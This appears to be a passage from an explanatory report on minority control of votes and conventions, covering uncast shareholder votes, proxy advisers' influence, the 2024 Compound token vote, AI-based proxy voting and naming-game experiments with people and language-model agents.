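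Some clients vote the shares themselves, but Brav and Li estimate that clients cast only about half of the votes their institutions don't. Suppose one shareholder owns 20 percent of a company and votes all of it, individuals own 26 percent, and institutions own the other 54 percent. At the average rates, the votes cast would be roughly as follows.

| Owner | Share of all votes | Votes cast |
|---|---|---|
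| Large shareholder | 20% | 20% |
| Individuals | 26% | 8% |
| Institutions and their clients | 54% | 48% |
| Total | 100% | 76% |

The large shareholder's 20 percent becomes about 26 percent of the votes cast. To win, the shareholder needs 32 percent of the other votes cast, instead of the 37.5 percent it would need if everyone voted. The advantage is real but modest, and a shareholder whom nearly everyone else opposes would still lose badly.

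Uncast votes also make it harder to assemble an opposition. In the largest companies, the ten biggest institutions own about 45 percent of the shares but cast only about 38 percent of the possible votes. It takes about 20 institutions to cast 45 percent. Leech's blocs of five or six holders would probably look less powerful in a modern American company if he counted only the votes that each institution actually casts.

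### How common dispersed ownership is

The importance of working control depends on how many companies have scattered owners. In *Corporate Ownership Around the World* (1999), Rafael La Porta, Florencio Lopez-de-Silanes and Andrei Shleifer traced the ultimate owners of the 20 largest listed companies in each of 27 wealthy economies, using 20 percent of the votes as their test of control. Only about 36 percent of the companies had no controlling shareholder and so fit Berle and Means's picture of the modern corporation. Families controlled about 30 percent of the companies and governments about 18 percent.

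Their sample contained only very large companies. *Corporate Control Around the World* (Aminadav and Papaioannou, 2019) covers 26,843 listed companies of all sizes in 85 countries in 2012. In 46 percent of them, a single person, family, government or other company had more than 20 percent of the votes. This figure includes majority owners, so it overstates how common minority control is.

The remaining 54 percent had no controller by this definition, but in more than four-fifths of them somebody held at least 5 percent. Only 9 percent of all the companies had no holder above 5 percent, like the Pennsylvania Railroad in 1929. These companies were mostly large and accounted for about 15 percent of total market value.

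More than three-quarters of listed companies in Russia, Romania and Kenya had a controlling shareholder, compared with fewer than 30 percent in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. The American data cover only 41 percent of listed companies, though, and most of the missing ones are small. Aminadav and Papaioannou found that controlling shareholders were least common in countries with an English legal tradition and where the law lets shareholders sue managers who abuse their position. This may be because people are more willing to hold a small stake if the courts will protect it, but a correlation across countries cannot show that the law caused the difference.

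They also checked the 20 percent rule against a method based on the Shapley-Shubik index, which takes account of the other holdings. The two gave the same answer for 90 percent of the companies. In 7 percent, only the index identified a controller, because the stake was below 20 percent and the other owners were scattered. In about 2 percent, only the rule identified a controller, because that holder had strong rivals. At the Russian gas producer Novatek, for example, the largest holder had about 28 percent, but three others had 23, 16 and 9 percent. The agreement is closer than Leech's results might suggest because many of the companies have either an owner with a very large stake or no large owner at all, and any sensible method will classify these the same way.

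Scholars still disagree about how scattered share ownership is in the United States. Clifford Holderness argued in *The Myth of Diffuse Ownership in the United States* (2009) that American ownership is about as concentrated as ownership elsewhere. In his sample of public companies, 96 percent had at least one shareholder with 5 percent or more of the stock, and these large shareholders together owned an average of 39 percent. A reply by Brian Cheffins and Steven Bank, *Is Berle and Means Really a Myth?* (2009), reviewed ownership studies from across the twentieth century and concluded that the separation of ownership and control remains a fair description of American companies, although the studies do not all agree.

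Much of this dispute is about which holdings and companies to count. Holderness set the bar at 5 percent, and his sample included many smaller companies, where large blocks are more common. A 5 percent holder can matter in a close vote but is far too small to control a company alone. None of the 185 British companies whose largest holding was under 10 percent passed even Leech's 90 percent test. Both sides can be right, because most American companies have large shareholders, but most of those shareholders do not control them. Companies like the Pennsylvania Railroad, where a challenger could find no large holder to persuade, have become rare.

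### The Compound vote of July 2024

Working control can also be studied outside ordinary companies, in online organisations that make decisions by token vote. In Compound Finance, a cryptocurrency lending system, holders of the COMP token vote on how to run the system and spend its money. Every vote is public, so researchers do not have to infer power from a list of owners.

In July 2024 a group called the Golden Boys, led by a large holder known as Humpy, asked for 499,000 COMP from Compound's treasury, worth about $24 million, to invest for a year in the group's own product. A version proposed on July 15 failed by 578,660 votes to 118,530, according to Tally's *Trust Setup for DAO investment into GoldCOMP* (2024). The votes in favour were also far short of the 400,000 that Compound required.

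The group tried again nine days later with Proposal 289, which passed on July 28 by 682,191 votes to 633,636, according to The Block's *$24 million Compound Finance proposal passed by whale over DAO objections* (2024). In two weeks, votes in favor had grown by more than 560,000 and votes against by only about 55,000. Michael Lewellen, a security adviser to Compound, linked the result to several accounts that had been buying COMP on the open market.

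The winning side cast 682,191 votes, about 6.8 percent of the total supply of 10 million COMP tokens, and turnout was about 13 percent. Only 57 addresses voted, according to Rekt's *The Humpy Dance*. Turnout was somewhat higher as a share of the tokens that people could vote, because the total supply includes the treasury's holdings. The winning vote count is an upper limit on the size of Humpy's bloc, since other holders may have supported the proposal for their own reasons, and one person whom Humpy named as a member of the group said he had not known about the vote.

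Reports also disagree about how much of the treasury was at stake. The Block and the proposal itself give 5 percent, while Bankless' *Compound Reels as Whale Voter Dominates DAO* gives a quarter. The 5 percent figure cannot be right, because the treasury would then have held nearly all the COMP in existence, including the 1.3 million tokens that people had just voted with.

Unlike Rockefeller in 1929, the Golden Boys persuaded few of the established voters, several of whom publicly opposed them. They won because the owners of most tokens did not vote, so less than 7 percent of the supply was enough to outvote the opposition. The tokens behind the winning votes were worth about $33 million at the market price, and their owners kept them after the vote.

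Critics called the vote an attack on Compound. Humpy replied that it was misleading to call it stealing, because the arrangement restricted what the group could do with the money. The trading firm Wintermute answered that Compound could not get the tokens back unless the Golden Boys carried out the withdrawal.

The group never received the money. Other voters quickly proposed measures to defend Compound, including one that would let a community committee cancel proposals that had already passed. Within days the Golden Boys agreed to withdraw Proposal 289 in return for a new product that would pay people for holding COMP, according to Unchained's *Compound Governance Attackers Agree to Cancel Proposal in Exchange for Staking Product*. Tally lists the proposal as cancelled.

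A bloc this small could win a single vote but could not keep what it had won once its opponents organised, so by Means's standard it never had working control. It still got a concession, much as activist investors get board seats from companies that would rather settle than fight. Humpy had been more successful in 2022 at Balancer, another cryptocurrency system, where he used several accounts to gather more than half of the votes. He passed proposals almost alone for months, until the two sides reached a settlement.

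## Influence over votes without owning shares

Investors who have never spoken to one another can vote as a bloc if they follow the same advice. The adviser does not need to own shares, so a list of shareholders does not reveal the bloc. Calculations of voting power based on that list therefore treat the bloc's members as separate voters. In the United States, most of this advice comes from two firms. Large fund managers have a similar effect, because a single team votes the shares bought with many people's savings. Some investors have begun to replace outside advisers with AI.

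### What proxy advisers do

The two dominant proxy advisers are Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS) and Glass Lewis. They sell investors research, voting recommendations and administrative help with casting votes (Congressional Research Service, 2025). ISS started in 1985 and had no competitors until Glass Lewis entered the market in 2003. By 2021 ISS had 48 percent of the market, measured by clients' assets, and Glass Lewis had 42 percent (Shu, *The proxy advisory industry*).

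Investors have so many proposals to vote on that they rely on advisers. Vanguard reported voting on 190,710 proposals at 13,432 companies, according to the Society for Corporate Governance's *Vanguard Releases Investment Stewardship Report* (2026). *The proxy advice industry and common owners' coordination* (Forsbacka, 2023) found that the average mutual fund voted on about 1,500 proposals in 2021. Most funds own too little of any one company to justify studying each proposal. An adviser can study a meeting's proposals once and sell the analysis to hundreds of clients.

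Regulation also encouraged funds to use advisers. In 2003 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator, required mutual funds to adopt voting policies and publish their votes. It added that a fund could show a vote was free of conflicts of interest by following a preset policy based on an independent firm's recommendations. Following an adviser therefore became legally safe as well as cheap. Cadence Capital Management, an investment firm that Forsbacka quotes, requires employees who want to depart from the recommendation to explain why in writing.

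Many investors let the adviser's system fill in their votes. On Glass Lewis's platform, each ballot arrives with the recommended choices already marked. If the investor does nothing, the platform submits the ballot on a date the investor chose earlier, usually four days before the meeting. *Custom Proxy Voting Advice* (Hu, Malenko and Zytnick, 2026) found that 25,046 funds on the platform submitted, on average, only 36 percent of their ballots by hand from 2011 to 2017.

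Critics call it robovoting when a fund automatically follows the recommendations of a proxy adviser such as ISS. Forsbacka found that about 800 funds, a quarter of ISS's client funds, voted with ISS on every proposal in 2021. A third did so at least 99 percent of the time. Agreement alone is weak evidence of robovoting, since most proposals are routine and funds in the data voted with ISS 92 percent of the time on average. But a fund that casts a thousand or more votes without once disagreeing with ISS is probably following its advice automatically.

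ISS's clients hold about 20 percent of the average company's shares, according to Forsbacka, while the largest single owner typically holds around 5 percent. If all the clients voted as ISS advised, ISS would direct a block as large as the one Means associated with minority control.

### How many votes a recommendation moves

It is hard to tell how many clients would have voted differently without the advice, because when ISS opposes a pay plan and investors vote against it, they may be doing so simply because the plan is bad. Malenko and Shen (2018) describe a way around this problem in a letter to the SEC that summarises their 2016 paper.

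The study covered "say-on-pay" votes, in which shareholders give a non-binding verdict on executives' pay. In 2010 and 2011, ISS first compared each company's total return to shareholders (dividends plus the change in the share price) with the median for its industry. If the company was below the median over both one year and three years, ISS examined its pay practices closely. Otherwise, ISS was likely to recommend a vote in favour.

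Companies just below this cutoff should closely resemble companies just above it, because a few days of luck in the stock market could put a company on either side. But ISS was more likely to oppose the pay plans of companies below the cutoff, so Malenko and Shen could attribute any sudden drop in support there to ISS's advice.

Their data covered 2,020 votes, of which 403 were at companies within five percentage points of the cutoff. The probability that ISS would oppose the plan rose from about 10 percent just above the cutoff to 25 percent just below it. The effect of a negative recommendation is the drop in support divided by the rise in this probability. In their graphs, which cover companies within ten points of the cutoff, support falls by about 5 percentage points and the probability rises by about 20, so the effect is 5/0.20, or 25 points. Their formal estimates were also about 25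 points.

There was no such drop in 2012, after ISS had abandoned the rule, or in director elections at the same companies during the original period. Glass Lewis's advice did not change at the cutoff either. The study's main weakness is that few companies were close to the cutoff, so the jump in ISS's recommendations is statistically weak, although wider samples gave similar results.

A 25-point effect gives ISS as much influence as a shareholder who casts a quarter of the votes. The side ISS supports then needs only a third of the other votes to win. If owners cast about three-quarters of all possible votes, this is like owning 19 percent of the company.

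Yet of the 256 pay plans ISS opposed, only 29 failed, and average support was 69 percent. Most investors who did not follow ISS backed management, so even a bloc of this size usually lost. But a company can respond to a large protest even when it wins the vote. Malenko and Shen cite research finding that more than 70 percent of American companies that faced at least 30 percent opposition later changed their pay policies.

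The effect was also larger where institutions' holdings were relatively scattered (41 points) than where they were concentrated (21 points). Shareholders are not spread across companies at random, so other differences between the companies may explain part of this gap. Still, the gap is what one would expect if small holders have less reason to do their own research.

Other researchers have reached different figures, partly because they measured different things. Choi, Fisch and Kahan, in *The Power of Proxy Advisors*, adjusted for company features that investors care about. Gosling, in *Better not to vote than to vote in ignorance*, describes a British estimate based on how the same institutions voted when they were among a company's ten largest investors and when they were not. Shu compared an adviser's clients with other investors voting on the same proposal. Carter, Carlock and colleagues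 (2026), in *Staying Alive*, only compared support for proposals that ISS favoured with support for those it opposed, so their figure includes cases where investors would have agreed with ISS anyway.

| Source | Votes studied | Difference associated with ISS's opposition |
|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues | Shareholder votes, with adjustments | 6–10% of votes |
| Gosling | British pay votes, 2015–2017 | 10–15% |
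| Malenko and Shen | American pay votes, 2010–2011 | 25 points |
| Shu | Director elections, ISS clients against other investors | 20 points among clients |
| Carter and colleagues | S&P 500 pay votes, first half of 2026 | 28 points |

Shu's figure could be too high if investors choose an adviser they already agree with. Forsbacka therefore followed funds as they became clients of ISS. The funds were about 10 percent more likely to vote with ISS in their first year, and more than 20 percent more likely within four years. Much of the influence seems to come after funds choose an adviser.

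None of these estimates covers a contest over who runs a company. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Shareholder Engagement* (2026) quotes a 64 percent increase in institutional support in such contests when Glass Lewis was favourable, but this is only a correlation, and the adviser and the investors had heard the same campaign. Hu and colleagues found that funds were substantially more likely to vote by hand when a meeting included a proxy contest. The share of votes that automatically follow the advice therefore shrinks when control is at stake, though people voting by hand can still follow it.

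### Do advisers lead investors or follow them?

Choi and colleagues argue that popular accounts greatly overstate ISS's power. In their view, much of its influence comes from collecting information that its clients already consider important. ISS has similarly argued that its advice matches investors' votes because it and the investors apply the same principles.

Malenko and Shen's results are hard to reconcile with this argument, at least for pay votes. If shared opinions explained much of the gap in votes between plans that ISS supported and plans it opposed, the raw gap would be much larger than the effect measured at the cutoff, but the two were almost the same.

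But the objection is right that an adviser is less free to use its influence than a large shareholder is. Shu found that advisers are more likely to change a recommendation after many investors have disagreed with it. A shareholder with a quarter of the votes can back an unpopular candidate every year, but an adviser that did this would probably lose clients, and its bloc would shrink.

Clients can also set their own voting policies. Hu and colleagues found that about 80 percent of the funds on Glass Lewis's platform received custom advice based on such policies, rather than only the firm's standard, or benchmark, recommendations. ISS has said that about 86 percent of the shares voted through it in 2022 were linked to custom policies. When funds with custom advice let the platform vote for them, 74.5 percent of their ballots matched the benchmark on every proposal, compared with 95.4 percent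 for funds without it. At meetings with an environmental or social proposal, the share for funds with custom advice was 58.6 percent.

This is the best evidence against counting an adviser's clients as a single bloc. An automatic vote can also be a considered one, since the investor may have decided months earlier how to vote on that kind of question. But a single different vote makes a ballot count as different, so agreement on individual proposals must be considerably higher than these percentages. Some custom policies also make only a few changes to the benchmark. The adviser's clients are probably a core that follows the standard advice, plus other investors who follow it on most questions.

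When shareholders follow the same advice, they also make the same mistakes, which do not cancel out as independent ones do. Matsusaka and Shu (2022), in *Does Proxy Advice Allow Funds to Cast Informed Votes?*, compared funds that relied on advice with funds that had downloaded the company's filings before voting. Glass Lewis's advice generally moved funds toward the votes that informed funds cast, but ISS's usually did not. The theoretical paper *Proxy Advisory Firms* adds that the option of buying advice reduces shareholders' incentive to do their own research. However, *The real effects of proxy advisors on the firm* reports that advisers' influence can raise the value of a company with dispersed shareholders. Those shareholders would have done little research anyway, so advice displaces less of it.

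### Fund managers with more than one voting team

Someone who invests in an index fund owns part of the fund, but the fund owns the shares and its manager normally votes them. BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street are together the largest shareholder in almost every S&P 500 company, according to *The Shareholder Democracy Lie* (Gramitto Ricci, Greenwood and Sautter, 2025). Their holdings are public, unlike an adviser's following, but the totals don't show that the money came from many separate savers. In the year when Vanguard cast its 190,710 votes, it supported none of the 241 environmental and social shareholder proposals it considered at American companies. That decision applied to all the shares it voted, whatever the individual savers thought.

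These managers have their own research staff and use proxy advisers as one source among several. Few of their funds follow ISS automatically. The managers form blocs of their own, and until recently each had one main team that decided how to vote.

The 2026 season was the first in which all three managers voted through more than one team. *The Big Three Shift Approach to Stewardship* (Katz, Tetelbaum and Braswell, 2025) describes the new arrangements. BlackRock created a separate team for its active investments. State Street created one for clients who want a policy focused on sustainability. That team considers the number of women and ethnic minorities on a board, while State Street's main policy is much less specific. Vanguard divided its funds between two subsidiaries, Vanguard Capital Management and Vanguard Portfolio Management.

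The change followed political and regulatory pressure on the managers. Crozier and colleagues point out that it also makes each team less likely to control more than 5 percent of a company. But the new teams are often very unequal in size. Vanguard's *Illustrative beneficial ownership information* (2026) calculates how the firm's holdings at the end of 2025 would have been divided.

| Company | Vanguard Capital Management | Vanguard Portfolio Management | Larger team's share |
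|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 718.6 million shares | 126.7 million shares | 85% |
| 3M | 39.5 million shares | 9.6 million shares | 80% |
| American Airlines | 33.2 million shares | 27.9 million shares | 54% |

Splitting the bloc 80–20 between two teams would weaken it only slightly, even if each team decided by its own coin toss. By the arithmetic for unequal holdings, the teams' typical combined lead for one side would fall by about 18 percent.

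In practice the teams are far from independent. Crozier and colleagues, who work for a firm that helps companies win shareholder votes, say that in their experience both teams at a manager "often vote in parallel". This is an informed impression, since they give no count. Vanguard's teams are unlikely to disagree often in 2026, because they are following identical policies for American companies that year (Westcott, *Vanguard Releases 2026 U.S. Voting Policies*). Their policies may diverge later. For now, the split gives companies and challengers more people to persuade, but probably doesn't add many independent votes.

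All three managers also let some investors choose how to vote their portion of the shares. Crozier and colleagues have seen little effect, because most investors either make no choice or choose the manager's policy. The alternatives include policies from ISS and Glass Lewis, so an investor who leaves a fund manager's voting bloc may join an adviser's bloc instead.

### AI takes over part of the work

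In January 2026, JPMorgan's asset management business, which manages more than $7 trillion for clients, cut ties with ISS and Glass Lewis, Fortune (2026) reported. It replaced them with an internal AI platform called Proxy IQ. The change covers votes at American companies, and JPMorgan planned to complete it in the first quarter, according to Banking Dive.

Fortune describes JPMorgan as relying solely on this platform, but the company memo describes a more limited role for the software than deciding how to vote. Proxy IQ manages the voting process, analyses data from more than 3,000 annual meetings and produces recommendations for portfolio managers, according to Private Banker International's *JPMorgan ends proxy advisers*. The AI has therefore taken over the adviser's job, while people at JPMorgan still choose what the system is for and receive its advice before the vote.

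How much those people decide depends on how often they reject a recommendation. Shu's work on voting platforms suggests that convenience affects how investors vote. Among investors who bought advice from both ISS and Glass Lewis, those who voted through ISS's platform agreed with ISS 13 percentage points more often, and those who used Glass Lewis's platform agreed with Glass Lewis 19 points more often. Some may have picked the platform of the adviser they preferred. Even so, a portfolio manager with thousands of votes to review could easily come to treat an AI recommendation as the default.

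Wells Fargo has also stopped relying on outside recommendations and now uses an in-house system that it built on Broadridge technology. Carter and colleagues call this system AI-enabled, but Crozier and colleagues mention AI only in connection with JPMorgan, so it is less clear how much of Wells Fargo's work the AI does.

The advisers are changing too. Glass Lewis plans to end its benchmark policy in 2027 and move clients to custom policies or ready-made themed ones. Its reports will present four perspectives on each vote. ISS now sells research without a recommendation, as well as a product that clients can adapt to their own policies.

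These changes had not visibly weakened ISS by the middle of 2026. Carter and colleagues found that the gap in support between pay plans ISS favoured and those it opposed had grown from 26 to 28 points in a year. The gap narrowed from 13.3 to 12.6 points for directors and from 35 to 23 for shareholder proposals on governance. ISS had also become more selective about which pay plans it opposed, and may have kept to the worst ones, which would widen the gap even if fewer investors were following its advice.

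### Whether a shared model creates a new bloc

An investor that builds its own voting system and applies its own policy takes votes away from the blocs that follow proxy advisers. JPMorgan's departure from ISS and Glass Lewis has this effect across the market, but it may make votes within JPMorgan more uniform if many of its portfolio managers now start from the same recommendation.

Replacing a proxy adviser with AI changes few votes if the AI follows the same guidelines. ECGI's *Can AI Be an Unbiased Proxy Advisor?* describes how researchers gave a large language model ISS's published guidelines and the arguments for and against each shareholder proposal, then asked it to recommend a vote. The resulting study, *Beyond Bias* (2026), reports that the model's recommendations closely matched those of ISS in most cases. Investors who gave their own AI systems these guidelines would therefore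 mostly recreate the ISS bloc, even if none of them paid ISS for advice.

The experiment does not show that investors with different policies would vote alike because they used the same model. If one investor's policy is to oppose directors who sit on more than four boards and another's is to allow up to six, a competent model should give them different answers about a director who sits on five. Custom policies should produce different votes among users of the same AI system at least as well as they do among clients of the same adviser.

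A shared model matters more where the policy leaves room for judgement. A policy may commit the investor only to supporting the candidates most likely to improve the company. Two investors with that policy and the same model would probably get the same answer, even when it is wrong. Cooley's *Key Updates in BlackRock's and Vanguard's 2026 US Proxy Voting Guidelines* (2026) notes that both managers have moved toward less prescriptive language and case-by-case evaluation. If other investors do the same and leave the evaluation to AI, the model will determine more of their votes.

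Suppose ten investors each cast 3 percent of the votes in a close board election. If they judge the candidates independently and are equally likely to favour either side, their votes typically produce a lead of about 9.5 percentage points for one side. If all ten follow the same model's recommendations, the lead is 30 points, even if they have all stopped using proxy advisers.

Such a bloc could be harder to notice than the one around ISS. Companies know who ISS is, can read its guidelines and often learn its recommendation before the meeting. They may not know which model an investor uses or what instructions the model has received. According to Crozier and colleagues, regulators are considering whether advisers and their clients must disclose their combined holdings when their joint influence over votes is large enough. A rule written for advisory firms might not cover investors who separately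 use the same software.

Researchers could still find evidence in the votes, which American mutual funds must publish. They could test for a new bloc as Shu tested for the old ones, by comparing how users of one model and other investors voted on the same proposals. The most informative cases would be contested elections in which the investors' written policies did not make clear how to vote.

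## Committed minorities in groups that do not vote

Institutions settle many matters without a vote. Officials in a ministry write briefings in the format their colleagues use, and board members adopt each other's names for a problem. They copy one another because work goes more smoothly when everyone does these things the same way. Social scientists call such a shared habit a convention.

A small group can sometimes change a convention without outvoting anyone. The members of a committed minority hold to one choice whatever the others do. Unlike Penrose's bloc, they have to win the others over. According to critical mass theory, a committed minority can convert the whole group once it reaches a certain size, while a slightly smaller one achieves very little. Its members need no special rank or wealth. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026)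 traces the idea to the sociologist Mark Granovetter's threshold model of 1978. In that model, people adopt a behaviour once enough of their peers have done so, so a small push can set off a long chain of imitation.

### How the naming game works

Researchers usually study conventions with the naming game, whose basic version Baronchelli (2017) describes in *A gentle introduction to the minimal Naming Game*. A group with no leader needs a word for some object. At each step, two randomly chosen members act as speaker and hearer. The speaker says one of the words they know for the object, or invents one if they know none. If the hearer knows that word, both forget all their other words. If not, the hearer adds it to the words they know.

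At first the group invents many words, on average one for every two people. The words spread through failed conversations, and everyone's list grows. Once the lists overlap enough, conversations start to succeed, and each success deletes the losing words. Agreement then comes quite suddenly. The whole group ends up with one word, although its members only talked in pairs.

Now suppose the group has already settled on word B, except for a few members who say only A and never change. *Social consensus through the influence of committed minorities* (Xie, Sreenivasan and colleagues, 2011) analyses this case with only two words. An ordinary member who hears A for the first time then knows both words, and keeps only the one they hear next. Most members still say B, so most of those who pick up A soon lose it, but the committed members keep reintroducing it.

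In a large group where anyone can meet anyone, the committed members win if they make up more than about 10 percent. Just below this threshold, about 65 percent of the group still know only B, while just above it, everyone ends up with A. A smaller minority could eventually win through a lucky run of meetings, but the expected wait grows exponentially with the size of the group, so in a large group this practically never happens. Above the threshold, the wait grows only with the logarithm of the group's size.

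The threshold is a fixed share of the group, so a committed minority would need about 100,000 people to change the word in a group of a million. Penrose's bloc needed only 3,000 to win a vote among a million people voting at random.

### Centola's experiment with people

In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (2018), Centola, Becker and colleagues tested the theory on 194 people recruited online and split into 10 groups of 20 to 30. Each group saw a picture of a face. In every round the software paired the members at random, and both members of a pair typed a name for the person in the picture. Each player gained 10 cents if the names matched and lost 10 cents if they differed. Players saw their partner's choice after each round but did not know who the partner was or how large the group was. They earned nothing extra if the whole group agreed.

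Every group soon settled on a name. Then several confederates of the researchers, whom the others took for ordinary players, all began entering the same alternative name and kept to it until the end. There were five pairs of groups. Confederates made up less than 25 percent of the players in one group of each pair and between 25 and 31 percent in the other.

The old name survived in all five groups with the smaller minorities, where an average of 6 percent of the ordinary players were using the new name at the end. In all five groups with the larger minorities, most ordinary players switched. Between 72 and 100 percent switched where confederates made up 25 to 27 percent of the group, and all switched where confederates made up 31 percent. The largest minority that failed was 21 percent, and the smallest that succeeded was 25 percent. In one pair of groups, a single extra confederate changed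 the outcome.

This is good evidence that a tipping point exists, because the researchers set the size of the minority and the results split cleanly. Ten groups playing one game are much weaker evidence for the exact figure, and Centola and colleagues warn that 25 percent is not a universal value.

Their explanation is that players use the name they have seen most often in their recent encounters. With a memory of about 12 encounters, this rule correctly predicted roughly 80 percent of the players' choices. If 15 percent of a group is committed to a new name and nobody else has switched yet, the chance that a given player has seen the new name in more than half of their last 12 encounters is about 0.07 percent. If 25 percent are committed, the chance is about 1.4 percent, or 20 times as high. Every player who switches makes the new name more common, so further switches become more likely.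 In simulations of a large group, this process takes off when about 24 percent are committed.

The supplement by Centola and colleagues shows how the threshold changes with the assumptions. It is a little above 10 percent if players remember four encounters, but 40 percent if they remember 100. It falls below 10 percent if they value a match on the new name twice as much as a match on the old one. By this reasoning, an office of mostly new staff should be easier to tip than one whose staff have worked together for decades.

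### Why estimates of the threshold differ

*Group interactions modulate critical mass dynamics in social convention* (Iacopini, Petri and colleagues, 2021) reviews a very wide range of other estimates. The table lists them alongside the results above.

| Evidence | Committed share needed |
|---|---|
| Basic naming game | About 10% |
| Models in which the strength of commitment varies | 10–40% |
| Centola and colleagues' experiment | Between 21% and 25% |
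| Studies of gender conventions in corporate leadership | 30–40% |
| Changes in English and Spanish usage | As little as 0.3% |

The corporate leadership figures are hypotheses that researchers drew from observation. The 0.3 percent figure comes from data on real changes in language, but nobody can test whether Spanish would have changed without the minority. Unsuccessful campaigns also leave fewer traces than successful ones, so historical accounts probably make small minorities look more effective than they usually are.

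Still, very low thresholds are possible in principle. Iacopini and colleagues simulated a naming game on the recorded contacts of 327 people at a French high school, where people talked in small groups as well as in pairs. When a group could agree on a word, it did so only about a third of the time, and otherwise its members kept any other words they knew. A single committed person converted the whole school in 95 percent of the runs. When groups always agreed if they could, as in the basic game, that person remained the new word's only supporter. Reluctance to settle on one word helps the new word spread because people who keep both words go on passing the new one to others.

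That result occurs only at certain degrees of reluctance. In simulations with 3 percent of members committed, groups converted completely when they agreed 41 percent of the time, but ended up with a lasting mixture of both words when they agreed 28 percent of the time.

Headcounts can also mislead because some people campaign harder than others. *Committed activists and the reshaping of status-quo social consensus* (Mistry, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) reports that about a tenth as many committed people are enough to convert a population when they are also more active in pushing their view. In its model, partisan divisions make a population harder to convert.

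Some of the variation comes from different definitions of success, so a minority could succeed by one definition and fail by another. Centola and colleagues counted a trial as successful if more than half of the ordinary players switched, within an average of 45 rounds. In their simulations, the threshold was the smallest minority that converted everyone in at least 99 percent of runs. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026), a study of groups of AI agents, instead uses the minority share at which half of the runs flip.

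### Groups made up only of AI agents

The spread is even wider when the players are copies of a large language model. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) ran the game with groups of 24 or 48 agents that chose between two letters and could see a record of their last few encounters. Once a group had settled on one letter, the researchers added agents that always played the other.

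The smallest committed group that could overturn a convention ranged from 2 percent with Llama-3-70B, which is one agent in a group of 48, to a majority of 67 percent with the older Llama-2-70b. Agents running Llama-3.1-70B abandoned one of the letters without any committed agents.

The reason is that the models favoured one letter, and sometimes this bias appeared only after the agents had interacted. Llama-3.1 agents with no history chose Q and M about equally often. But after two failed encounters, an agent that had played M and then Q went back to M 85 percent of the time, while an agent that had played Q and then M went back to Q only 45 percent of the time. Asymmetries like this add up over many encounters, and a test of one agent alone would miss them.

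In *Indirect tipping* (2026), Flint, Aiello and colleagues measured thresholds for many pairs of words in four other models. They took the probabilities of each choice directly from the model and used them to calculate what a very large population would do. The table shows their results for some names of emotions in populations of DeepSeek agents.

| Established word | New word | Committed share needed |
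|---|---|---|
| Sadness | Joy | 3% |
| Joy | Sadness | Over 63% |
| Joy | Anger | 21% |
| Anger | Joy | 29% |
| Trust | Anticipation | None |
| Anticipation | Trust | Impossible at any size |

The payoff for matching was the same whichever word the agents used, so the differences come from the model's biases. A population of AI agents therefore has no single critical mass. Flint and colleagues also found that in small populations the threshold changes with the number of agents. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) reports that the effect of group size on these dynamics differs between models.

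People may have leanings of this kind too. Centola and colleagues chose new names that were about as natural as the old ones, such as "Mary", so their 25 percent applies to a choice between two equally good options. Institutions rarely face such an even choice. A minority could need far fewer members if its colleagues already find what it promotes appealing, and far more if they find it awkward.

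A minority may be able to keep a group from agreeing even when it is too small to win the group over. In *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026), populations of AI agents tried to reach a common opinion, and up to 10 percent of the agents were stubborn. The stubborn agents hardly pulled the average opinion toward their own, but the share of populations that reached agreement fell from 100 percent to zero for Llama and from 100 to 83 percent for Gemma-4B.

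### People and AI agents in the same group

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, had people and AI agents play a game together in sessions of 24 players and 40 rounds. In each round, the players met in random pairs, looked at the same abstract figure, and each wrote one English sentence describing it. They then saw their partner's sentence and earned more money the closer the two sentences were in meaning. The people, who came from Chinese universities, knew that some partners might be AI agents but not how many.

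The researchers measured agreement as the average similarity of the players' final descriptions, where 1 would mean that they were identical.

| AI agents | People | Agents' share | Final agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 0% | 0.70 |
| 3 | 21 | 12.5% | 0.75 |
| 8 | 16 | 33.3% | 0.53 |
| 12 | 12 | 50% | 0.59 |
| 18 | 6 | 75% | 0.73 |

With three agents, the group agreed slightly more than people did without agents, and it used human descriptions. The agents appeared to move toward the people more than the reverse, although three agents are too few to be sure. With eight or 12 agents, the people moved more than the agents did, but the group agreed much less. With 18 agents, agreement was strong again and the agents led it.

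The content changed as well. The group with three agents settled on words such as "rabbit" and "sit", while the group with 18 described the same figure with words such as "triangle" and "asymmetrical". Another AI model rated how much each group's final description relied on comparison with real things, and gave the smaller group about 80 percent and the larger group 5 percent.

Chen and colleagues write that the eight agents in the one-third group contributed 60.7 percent of the final words, but this figure is a score adjusted for the number of people and agents. It compares how often each side used the words that lasted to the end of the game, counting only the first three rounds after each word appeared. A score of 50 percent would mean that each agent contributed as much as each person. At 60.7 percent, an agent contributed about one and a half times as much as a person, so the agents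 accounted for roughly 44 percent of the early uses.

The number of participants implies that Chen and colleagues ran only one session for each mix. Players in a session influence one another, so the 24 descriptions from one group are not independent results, and a group can do badly for reasons unrelated to its mix. The drop at one-third has the best support, because the researchers ran two more sessions with eight agents and changed only the agents' instructions. Agreement was not significantly different from the original session when the agents were told to imitate their partners, and was almost 10 percent lower when they were told to keep to their own wording. But with a smaller AI model, agreement rose to 0.73, so even this drop depends on the model.

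The agents in the main sessions were told only to earn as many points as they could, so they were not a committed minority like Centola's confederates. They had influence partly because they were copies of one model. Their first descriptions were much more alike than the people's and changed less from round to round. The smaller model's wording was less steady, which may be why the people in its session agreed mostly among themselves.

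After the game, people reviewed nine of their encounters. They guessed whether each partner had been a person or an AI agent, and rated how willing they would be to adopt the partner's description. When they thought the partner was an AI, they rated their willingness almost half a point lower on a five-point scale, other things being equal. They were more willing to adopt descriptions close to what the whole group was saying. As agents became more common, their wording moved closer to the group's norm, and people's resistance to descriptions they attributed to AI weakened. In the group with 18 agents, people preferred those descriptions. But people agreed less with their group's final description when agents dominated.

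These answers fit the idea that people conformed without being persuaded. But the reversal rests on just six people, and the ratings record what people said afterwards rather than what they did in the game. People may also have guessed "AI" because they already disliked a description.

### Simulated people and political beliefs

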